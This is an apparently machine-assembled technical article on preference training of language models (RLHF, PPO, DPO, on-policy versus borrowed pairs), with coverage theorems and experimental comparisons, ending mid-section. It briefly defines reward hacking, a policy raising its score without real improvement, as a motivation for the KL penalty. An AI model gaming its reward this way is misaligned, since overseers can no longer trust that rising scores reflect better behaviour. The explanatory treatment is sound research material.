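# Training a model on preference pairs drawn from its own outputs

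## Preference pairs and where their responses come from

In preference training, developers take a request and two responses to it, mark one response as better, and adjust a language model's parameters to make that response more probable relative to the other. This stage comes after pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate good answers. Comparisons are useful when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which a reader can choose between even though no equation ranks them.

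The two responses in a preference pair may come from the model in training, from a different model or from a person. Developers disagree about how much the source matters. Some want at least part of the data to come from the model itself, while others have trained well-known models on pairs that include none of the model's own responses. The choice affects safety as well as quality, since a modest sample of a model's own responses will seldom contain its rarest and worst ones.

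Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for anything that selects actions with certain probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. The probability of a response several hundred tokens long is so small that researchers work with its logarithm. For a given prompt, the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so training can raise the probability of some responses only by lowering the probability of others.

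A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. A judge decides which response is chosen and which is rejected. The judge can be a paid labeler, a second language model with written instructions, or a program that checks the answer to a mathematical problem. The labels are relative, so a chosen response may still be poor.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

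The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It started with simulated robots and Atari games, and work at OpenAI later brought it to chat assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers the contractors wrote, and then had the contractors rank four to nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Most of the responses came from the supervised models and some from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so these early pairs came largely from the same model family that was being trained. Labels of this kind are noisy regardless of who wrote the responses, and these labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

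No team can ask a labeler about every response that a model produces during training. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores with choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that minimize the average of −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the labeled pairs.

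The policy then has to earn high scores without straying far from where it began. Its objective is

average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

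The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy will drift toward responses that score well for bad reasons. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token to limit reward hacking.

They optimized the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm. The current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. The update then makes tokens more probable where the result exceeded the estimate and less probable where it fell below it. A clipping rule limits each change. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this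 lets the trainer reuse one batch of responses for several updates before drawing the next. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) traces group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that has no critic, to DeepSeekMath, from the company DeepSeek. In GRPO, the policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer counts as good or bad according to whether it scores above or below the group's average.

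### The DPO loss

PPO is laborious. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once, against two for the method they survey. That method, direct preference optimization (DPO), comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For each pair the trainer computes

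loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The logarithm in the first term is the chosen response's log-ratio. It is positive if that response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less probable. The second term contains the same log-ratio for the rejected response. The difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β, is the margin. The function σ turns the margin into the probability that a Bradley-Terry judge would make the same choice as the actual judge, and the negative logarithm turns a low probability into a high loss.

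DPO is linked to RLHF by a known result about the best possible policy for the objective above. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore say that the policy is also a reward model. However, this equivalence concerns the optimum. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a fall in the DPO loss during training is not guaranteed to raise the expected reward, and a finite set of pairs determines the policy only on the responses it contains.

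A worked example shows what does and does not affect the loss. Suppose β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so for every pair both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = ln 2, about 0.693. Suppose that after some updates the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is about 0.474.

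Now suppose the log-ratios are −1 and −6. The chosen response has dropped to 37% of its starting probability and the rejected one to about 0.25%. The gap is still 5, so the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.474. The lost probability has moved to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not constrain which ones. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice.

The size of each update also depends on the margin. The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight β × σ(−margin). The σ factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 once the margin reaches 0.5, so a pair has less effect as the policy orders it correctly by a wider margin. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference because a smaller gap in the log-ratios is enough to lower the loss. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization,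 a gap of 1 would bring the loss down to 0.474.

The DPO loss needs only the probabilities of two given responses, so the policy need not have written either one. The RLHF objective is an average over the policy's own outputs, so training must keep sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues recommended sampling both responses from the reference model but did so in only one of their three main experiments. In that experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote four continuations of each of 25,000 film review openings, and a sentiment classifier sorted them into pairs. For summaries of forum posts, they used human comparisons of responses from a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used a public set of 170,000 conversations from an unidentified large model, and first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. Later researchers have applied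 the loss to image generators, which also need not have produced the images in the pairs.

### Four separate choices

That freedom leaves a developer with four decisions: where the chosen response comes from, where the rejected one comes from, whether new pairs replace the old ones during training, and who or what judges the responses. Papers often conflate these decisions.

The two responses in a preference pair can come from different sources. In a self-generated pair, both come from some version of the model in training. Other pairs contain none of the model's own outputs. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models, took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. In a mixed pair, such as an expert's answer preferred over the model's own attempt, the attempt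 is a self-generated negative, but the pair as a whole is not self-generated.

Refreshing can be more or less frequent. Lanchantin and colleagues measure it by the number of updates between one synchronization of the response-writing model with the policy and the next. That number is infinite in offline DPO and one in online DPO, where each update uses pairs that the latest policy has just written. The researchers also tried 5, 10 and 100. Iterative DPO is normally closer to offline DPO, because the developer trains on a whole dataset, has the improved model write another, and repeats.

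Self-generated pairs can form a fixed dataset, as in *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a model to carry out research tasks over many steps. The fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task, and the developers scored them and paired the two best with the two worst. They kept a pair only if the preferred attempt scored strictly higher, which left about 21,000 pairs for one round of offline DPO.

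The judge can change the outcome of training even when the same model writes the responses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of its own fresh responses, with a large PaLM 2 as judge. When they instructed the judge to favor shorter summaries, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Their judge agreed with human labels roughly 71% of the time, close to the rate at which InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other. They also mention concurrent work in which the policy judges its own responses, though a pair can be self-generated without the policy also judging it.

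### On-policy and online

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe where a response came from, while "offline" and "online" describe when the pairs are collected. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the policy as it stands when the update is made. A response from another model, a person or an earlier version of the policy is off-policy. Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, and online training gathers newly labeled pairs as it goes, continuously or in rounds. For example, a developer who collects new pairs from a stronger outside model every week is training online and off-policy.

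A fixed set of self-generated pairs is on-policy for only one update. After that, the policy has changed but the pairs have not, so Guo and colleagues class such data as off-policy. They divide distribution shift, the difference between the responses in the data and those the current model produces, into two parts. An initial shift exists if another model wrote the data, and a gradual shift develops as training moves the policy away from its starting point. Using self-generated pairs removes the initial shift, but only refreshing them during training addresses the gradual one. To test whether the initial shift is real, Guo and colleagues computed how probable responses from GPT-2 Large and a PaLM 2 model were under GPT-2 Large. The PaLM 2 responses were clearly less probable.

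Papers use "online" and "on-policy" loosely enough to mislead readers. *BPO* (2024) calls training online if it draws on intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy only if it does so consistently. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls training in batches "on-policy", but acknowledges in a footnote that such methods are only partially online.

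*P²-DPO* (2026), a method for models that take images as input, gives the widest definition, counting any response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability. A response from another source could therefore qualify. The paper argues that DPO cannot teach what the reference model would never produce, because the gradient vanishes as the reference probability goes to zero. This argument is too strong. A language model ordinarily gives every sequence of tokens some probability, and at the start of training the σ factor is one half for every pair, however improbable its responses. A milder concern remains about data far from what the model usually produces, and theorems about coverage (how well the sampled responses represent those that matter) make that concern precise.

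The table places five common arrangements according to the four choices.

| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | New responses during training | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Any model or person | Any model or person | None | People or a strong language model |
| Self-generated, fixed pairs | Starting model | Starting model | None | Reward model, language model or checking program |
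| Iterative DPO | Policy at the start of the round | Policy at the start of the round | Every round | Reward model, language model or checking program |
| Online DPO | Current policy | Current policy | Every update | Reward model, language model or checking program |
| PPO | No pairs; current policy writes single responses | No pairs | Every update or every few updates | Reward model, fitted beforehand to pairs |

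Online DPO is on-policy throughout and PPO very nearly so. Iterative DPO starts each round on-policy and drifts until the next.

### What sampling leaves out

Every method that relies on the model's own responses needs those responses to differ in quality. In their mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped problems where the answers were all right or all wrong. In the runs that mixed mathematics with general requests, this removed roughly half the mathematics samples in each batch. GRPO has the same limit, as *RePO* (2025) points out. If every response in a group earns the same reward, none is above or below the average, so the group contributes no reward signal.

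For arithmetic problems, this takes some extra computing time. It could matter much more for harmful outputs so improbable that ordinary sampling seldom or never produces them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses. A training run that samples 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of containing even one such answer, and the judge must still recognize it. Yet an assistant that answers ten million requests a day would give such an answer about ten times a day. With off-policy data, a developer can write the dangerous answer, or take it from another model, and mark it as rejected. But then the training signal comes from text that the policy would hardly ever have produced, and its effect on the policy's own rare failures is uncertain. Fresh samples show only what the model currently does often enough to be sampled, and whether training on them also changes rarer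 behavior is an empirical question.

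## What proofs show about the data a model needs

Theorists use a ratio of probabilities to measure what a dataset leaves out. For a response y to a prompt x, the ratio is π(y | x) / μ(y | x), where μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data and π is a policy the developer might want to end up with. If π gives a response a probability of 0.2 and μ gives it 0.001, the ratio is 200, so the response is 200 times rarer in the data than in the output of π. The largest ratio over all prompts and responses is called the coverage coefficient, and a small coefficient means good coverage. In most of the theorems below, μ is the reference model, so the first pairs come from the model's own outputs.

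### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: A is good, B is mediocre and C is harmful. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.49999 and 0.00001. The data compare only A with B, and the judge prefers A. Here are two policies that DPO might produce, with β = 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
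| Reference | 0.5 | 0.49999 | 0.00001 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Safe policy | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.39 |
| Harmful policy | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.585 | 7.2 |

Both trained policies make A ten times as probable as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio, so no number of further comparisons between A and B would distinguish the two policies.

Fresh samples would reveal the harm, because two in three responses from the harmful policy are C, and a judge who saw them could mark them as rejected. C would show up well before it became that common, since a batch of 500 responses has a more than 99% chance of containing it once its probability reaches 1%. But if its probability stayed at 0.00001, even a batch of 10,000 would contain it only about one time in ten. Fresh sampling therefore catches a harm that training has made common but usually misses one that stays rare.

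### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the first half of this observation in *The Importance of Online Data*. They compared offline methods such as DPO with online RLHF, and asked how much of the response space the reference model must cover for each method to have a guarantee.

The strongest of the three conditions is global coverage, which requires one finite coefficient to hold for every possible policy. That includes a policy that always gives the reference model's least likely response, so the coefficient must be at least one divided by that response's probability. Local coverage is weaker because it concerns only policies whose KL divergence from the reference is below some limit. Single-policy coverage is weaker still and concerns only the target policy. The three-response example shows how much these conditions differ.

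| Condition | Policies the reference must cover | Coefficient in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All | 100,000 |
| Local | All with a KL divergence of at most 0.39 | About 5,100 |
| Single-policy | The safe policy | 1.8 |

Real responses are much longer, which makes the global coefficient extremely large. If a model gives each token of some ten-token response a probability of 0.001, the coefficient is at least 10³⁰.

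Song and colleagues proved that DPO can fail without global coverage even when it has learned its data well. They assumed that the reward a DPO policy implies, β times the log-ratio, is close to the true reward on average over responses from the reference model. In their counterexample, the reference model produces two responses and never a third. If the implied rewards of the first two are both too low by 0.01 and β = 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% must go to the third response. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity.

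With global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the penalized objective is guaranteed to be at most a constant times C√ε, where C is the global coefficient and ε is the average squared error of the implied reward.

Online RLHF fits its reward model to the same offline pairs, so it has no extra information about the judge's preferences. It does sample from the policy, which lets the trainer measure the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. The DPO loss also compares the policy with the reference model, but only on responses in the dataset.

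The proof for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, which developers can enforce by clipping. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, and the trained policy must do at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective. The trained policy's average reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R′, so its penalty, β × KL, cannot exceed 2R′, and its KL divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β. The data therefore only needs to cover policies within that limit, which is local coverage. The resulting bound has the same form as DPO's, with the local coefficient in place of the global one.

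How much protection this gives depends on the numbers. With β = 0.1 and scores between −1 and 1, the limit on the divergence is 20. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers C has a divergence of only 11.5, so the limit excludes nothing and the local coefficient equals the global one. Online RLHF might not avoid the harmful policy either. A reward model trained without examples of C might score it 1.16 above A, and the best policy for that reward model gives C a probability of 0.67. If C's true reward were 2 below its score, this mistake would add only 0.00004 to the average squared error, because the reference model rarely produces C. Song and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that a policy with a bounded KL divergence can still make some responses exponentially more probable than before.

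The failure proof requires a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models ordinarily do not assign. It also shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but not whether training would find that policy. Song and colleagues used simulations to examine what training does. In one, the data covered half of 500 unrelated responses, and DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data gave no information about their rewards. In another, 100 responses were described by the same 16 numerical features. The pairs covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one, yet both DPO and an online method made the best response more probable and the preferred responses in the data less probable. When responses have features in common, comparisons between some of them can teach the model about others.

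The same analysis led to a hybrid algorithm, HyPO. At each step the trainer computes the DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs and samples new responses from the current policy. It uses these responses, which need no labels, to estimate the KL divergence, and adds that estimate to the loss as a penalty. In the three-response example, the penalty breaks the tie in favor of the safe policy, whose divergence is 0.39, compared with 7.2 for the harmful policy. The penalty uses no information about harm, so it would count equally against a harmless response that had become as common.

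When a model of 2.8 billion parameters was trained to summarize forum posts, HyPO achieved a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, with GPT-4 as judge. HyPO also had a lower divergence, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO. PPO still did better than HyPO. Song and colleagues concluded that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online training, and suggested that a separate reward model may generalize better.

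### Faster learning from fresh labels

HyPO's new responses are unlabeled. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes the case where the judge labels the new responses, so each round adds new information about preferences as well as new text.

The analysis uses a simple family of policies:

π_θ(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(θ · φ(x, y))

The features φ(x, y) are a list of d numbers describing the response, and θ is a list of weights that training adjusts. The reference model has θ = 0. Learning the target means finding its weights θ*, which lie within distance R of 0.

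In this setting, coverage depends instead on how much the features vary in the data, because comparing two responses with the same value of a feature gives no information about that feature's weight. The coverage coefficient compares the variation in the target's responses with the variation in the sampler's, in the worst direction. Let C(r) be the largest coefficient for any sampler within distance r of the target. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r), although it may be far smaller.

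For a learner that has only pairs from the starting model, the paper proves a lower bound. In the worst case, n pairs leave an error in θ of at least the order of √(C(R)/n). Getting the error down to ε therefore takes at least the order of

C(R) / ε² pairs.

No choice of loss function gets around this, because the bound applies to every way of using the pairs.

On-policy DPO can escape it by improving its own data:

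1. The starting policy is within R of the target. It writes n pairs of responses, and the judge labels them.
2. DPO fits new weights to this batch. With high probability, their squared distance from the target is at most a constant times C(R)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.
3. If n is above a threshold of the order of C(R), the new distance r₁ is a fixed fraction of R.
4. The new policy writes the next batch. Because it is closer to the target, its coefficient is at most C(r₁), so an equally large batch supports a more accurate fit.
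5. The distance shrinks by at least the same factor each round, until noise in the labels stops it at a squared error of about R²/n.

Coverage can improve very quickly. If C(r) were as large as e^(2r), it would be about 22,000 at a distance of 5, 148 at 2.5, and 7 at 1. The total number of pairs on-policy DPO needs is, apart from logarithmic factors, the larger of

R² / ε² and C(R) × ln(R/ε).

With R = 5, C(R) = 22,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the offline learner needs about 220 million pairs and the on-policy learner about 250,000. Both need a first batch on the order of C(R) pairs. The on-policy learner's advantage comes after that batch, because poor coverage then increases only the offline learner's data requirement.

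The lower bound depends on the coverage of whichever model wrote the responses, whether or not it is the model being trained. A fixed dataset from a source already close to the target could therefore beat one that the policy wrote itself. The theorem shows an advantage for fresh pairs over fixed pairs from a starting model far from the target.

It also relies on strong assumptions. Some policy in the family must match the target exactly, the target's responses must vary in every feature direction, and the judge must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. If the judge has different preferences, the policy converges to one that fits those preferences instead.

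The results of the accompanying experiments are in the predicted direction. On general chat, three on-policy rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over off-policy data raised it to 41.3%. But each on-policy round also added new reward-model labels, so the gain does not come only from the source of the responses.

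Under a further assumption about how fast coverage worsens with distance, the best schedule uses a large batch at the start, when coverage is bad, another at the end, when precision matters, and smaller ones in between.

A designed sampler removes the dependence on the starting model's coverage. It is based on G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses experiments to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Before training, the developer computes a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that spreads the comparisons across all feature directions. Half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy. The designed half of the first batch ensures that the resulting policy has good coverage, which allows training on the second batch to reach the target accuracy. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² pairs each are enough.

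The sampler with the best guarantee in the paper is only half on-policy. It would be hard to use with a language model because building it requires known features and a separate calculation over the possible responses for every prompt.

### When online and offline training have the same optimum

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It proves that, under ideal conditions, online RLHF and offline DPO end at the same policy, regardless of coverage or the number of pairs. Three researchers, including Swamy, worked on both this paper and the one by Song and colleagues.

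RLHF and DPO find the same policy if the reward models available to RLHF are exactly the reward functions that the available policies imply. Fitting a reward model to the pairs then searches the same set of functions as DPO, with the same measure of fit, so both methods select the same reward function. The reinforcement learning stage looks for the best policy under that function, which is the policy DPO already found. The proof also assumes that both methods optimize perfectly and, when there is a reference model, that the best-fitting policy is among those available.

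Song and colleagues depart from these conditions by bounding the reward model, and their separation between RLHF and DPO depends on that bound. DPO's implied reward has no natural upper limit, because a log-ratio can grow without bound as the reference probability approaches zero. If the explicit reward model were also unbounded, it could give an unseen response an enormous score, and RLHF would then fail as DPO does. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and call such a reward model unrealistic.

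Whether the result from Swamy and colleagues or the fast convergence theorem applies depends on where the labels on fresh responses come from. In Swamy and colleagues' setting, the reward model that labels these responses has learned about preferences only from the original pairs, so sampling and scoring more text adds no new human judgments. In the convergence theorem, the judge has access to the true preferences, and every round reveals more of them.

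Swamy and colleagues also doubt that the KL term explains why online methods do better in practice. Adding a KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and some successful offline methods don't explicitly penalize divergence from a reference model. In their experiments, online DPO outperformed offline DPO even though both used the same regularizer and neither used extra human data, so at least one of the ideal conditions must not hold in real training.

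A related proof concerns SPIN, a method in which the chosen response is a human demonstration and the rejected one is the model's own attempt. For a simplified version with a linear loss and fresh samples, the average update is identical to that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because probabilities sum to one, lowering the probability of the model's own samples with equal weight contributes nothing to the update on average. DPO's logarithmic loss weights pairs unequally, so this cancellation does not carry over to it directly.

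### The cost of finding an unlikely response

All the on-policy results require a first batch large enough to contain something useful. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a two-armed bandit, a problem with only two possible responses. The better response has a reward of 1 and a very small probability p under the reference model. The other has a reward of 0.5 and probability 1 − p.

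Online DPO samples two responses per round. If the better response has a small probability p, both samples are nearly always the common response. A pair of identical responses has a loss of ln 2 under every policy, so it provides no training signal. The policy can therefore stay unchanged, with the same odds in the next round. After 1/(2p) rounds, the chance that the better response has never appeared is still roughly 37%. Xie and colleagues let p shrink as β does, and found that online DPO can remain at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. The bound also holds for iterative and offline DPO.

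*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, online DPO needs at least about as many labels as the smaller of the single-policy coverage coefficient and e^(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference model to get a very good one by chance.

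Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because the learner samples whatever the policy produces. Their alternative, XPO, adds one term to the online DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses already drawn from the reference model. This pushes the policy toward responses that nobody has labeled. With this term, the number of labels required no longer depends on the reference model's coverage.

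The amount of computation is harder to reduce. Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm that reaches responses only by sampling must, in the worst case, still draw about as many responses as the coverage coefficient, again up to a ceiling set by β, unless it labels a sizable share of all possible responses. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, meets this requirement with unlabeled draws. It first samples pairs from the reference model and sends the judge only those whose features differ enough from those already seen. In a second phase, it sifts through many unlabeled draws to select each pair, and the judge scores every pair selected. The number of labels does not grow with the coverage coefficient. This tradeoff is worthwhile when human labels are expensive and sampling takes little computation.

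### Rare harms

In these bandit proofs, the unlikely response is the best one. When the unlikely response is harmful instead, as C is, the coverage coefficient barely reflects it. The target policy should produce C less often than the reference model does, so C's ratio is below one and cannot be the largest. The single-policy coefficient in the three-response example is therefore only 1.8, close to perfect, even though a developer would have to draw 100,000 responses on average to see C once.

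Guarantees about average reward are similarly insensitive. Suppose C's reward is 2 below A's and β is 0.1. A policy could give C a probability of 0.003, which is 300 times the reference model's, and still be within 0.01 of the best possible value of the penalized objective. Because the theorems assume bounded rewards, they also can't represent a harm so bad that it is unacceptable however rare it is. The KL penalty doesn't help with a failure that the reference model already has, because it neither penalizes keeping C at 0.00001 nor rewards removing it. Song and colleagues note that their method may not address toxic behavior.

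The convergence theorem for on-policy DPO also covers rare responses. If the learned weights are within ε of the target's, the probability of every response is within a factor of e^(2ε) of its target value. But the required batch size grows in inverse proportion to the smallest variation of any feature among the target's responses. If C has a feature that no other response shares, that variation is roughly C's own probability or less, and the required batch size is again at least on the order of 100,000. If C shares its features with common bad responses, the model can learn to avoid C without ever producing it.

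The designed sampler would sample even an isolated C. When each of the three responses has its own feature, the sampler divides the designed half of the batch evenly among them, so at least one in six responses in the whole batch is C. It can do this only because the developer has listed every possible response in advance.

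## Experiments that change only the source of the responses

The proofs concern worst cases, or judges who follow a known formula. To test how the source of the responses affects training with ordinary models and judges, researchers train the same starting model twice with the same loss and prompts, changing only that source.

Guo and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in 2024. They compared training on a fixed dataset with training on the policy's own fresh responses, which a language model judged during training. They did this with DPO and two related losses: IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once the chosen response is ahead by a set margin. The tasks were summarizing forum posts and answering requests helpfully and harmlessly. Human raters preferred the output of the model trained on its own responses about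 66% of the time, averaged over the three losses.

That comparison changed two things at once, because the responses came from the policy and training kept adding newly labeled ones. Most later experimenters add no new labels during training. They sample one batch of self-generated pairs from the starting model, train on it offline, and compare the result with offline training on borrowed pairs, in which other models or people wrote both responses. These experiments test the initial distribution shift but not the gradual one.

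### Evidence for self-generated pairs

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, made this comparison with EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages. They took 20,000 English prompts and machine translations of them into six other languages, sampled 64 responses to each version of each prompt, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. As the rejected one, they used the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt, which is poor but not necessarily the worst. They ran DPO once per language and once on all seven languages together, and tested both kinds of run in every language, giving 14 settings. The test was EuroEval, which has 32 datasets on subjects such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and grammar.

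Training on self-generated pairs raised the score in 10 of the 14 settings. The largest gain was 3.6 points, in Italian, and the largest loss was 1.3 points. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on responses from aya-3B, a multilingual model a third of its size, the score rose by no more than 1.7 points in any setting and fell slightly in several.

They conclude that the gap comes from who wrote the responses, not from how good the responses were. Their results support this only modestly. In the joint runs, the average gain over the seven languages was 0.4 points for self-generated pairs and 0.2 for borrowed ones, and the borrowed pairs did better in Danish and Italian. The difference is larger in some of the single-language runs. Italian, for example, rose by 3.6 points with self-generated pairs and fell by 0.5 with borrowed ones.

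The borrowed pairs may also have been poor. Aya-3B gained almost nothing on EuroEval from training on its own responses. Its score rose in 7 of 14 settings and never moved by more than 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues sampled it at a temperature of 0.1, against 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and at 0.1 a model's 64 answers to one prompt are very similar. The chosen and rejected responses then differ little, which gives the model little to learn from in DPO. Taking the pairs from an outside model as strong as EuroLLM-9B, sampled at the same temperature, would have been a fairer test.

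Zhang and colleagues also tried online DPO on the Danish tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. Offline training gained about 0.6 points and kept the gain, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. This conflicts with the result from Guo and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases, but they call the test only suggestive because it covers one language and one online method.

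Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, varied the sources of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on about 5,800 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The chosen response was either the best of eight sampled answers or the dataset's worked solution. The rejected response was either the worst of the eight or an answer from a weak Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4, given the correct solution, picked the best and worst answers and later graded the test answers. The table gives the percentage of test answers that earned full marks, which required both a correct result and correct reasoning, on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test the models had not trained for.

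| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Worked solution | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen 7B | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Worked solution | Qwen 7B | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

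For the 33-billion-parameter model, self-generated pairs came first on MATH and joint first on SuperCLUE-Math. Entirely borrowed pairs tied with them on SuperCLUE-Math and trailed by 1.3 points on MATH, which is less than the standard error of such a difference on 2,000 questions. Mixing sources within a pair lowered the model's SuperCLUE-Math score. It fell 7.3 points below the starting level when the chosen response was a worked solution and the rejected one was the model's own attempt, and 4.7 points below when these were reversed, although both arrangements raised its MATH score. Yan and colleagues say that pairing worked solutions with a model's own wrong answers is common in industry. Such pairs may have lowered the score because their responses differ in style as well as in correctness.

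The 13-billion model shows a much wider gap, but its best row is not really self-generated. Yan and colleagues trained it on the 33-billion model's responses, because it wrote too few good solutions of its own. They argue that the two models share their training data and so write alike. Their measurements bear this out only in part. The 13-billion model gave the tokens in those chosen responses a typical probability of about 40%, compared with 70% from the model that wrote them and 19% for the worked solutions. So the smaller model improved on text from a stronger relative, text that was fairly probable under its own distribution without being its own. (The pooled averages that Yan and colleagues report for this model give each test the other's weight, so the separate scores are the better guide.)

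### The model's earlier training

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the better source of responses depends on the model being trained. They took one set of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts with responses from various language models. For the other set, they sampled two responses to each of the same prompts from the model being trained. The same small reward model, PairRM, labeled both sets.

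The outcome measure is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with stored answers from GPT-4. The score is the model's win rate, statistically corrected for length because judges of this kind tend to prefer longer answers. Each row of the table shows one starting model's scores after one round of DPO on each source.

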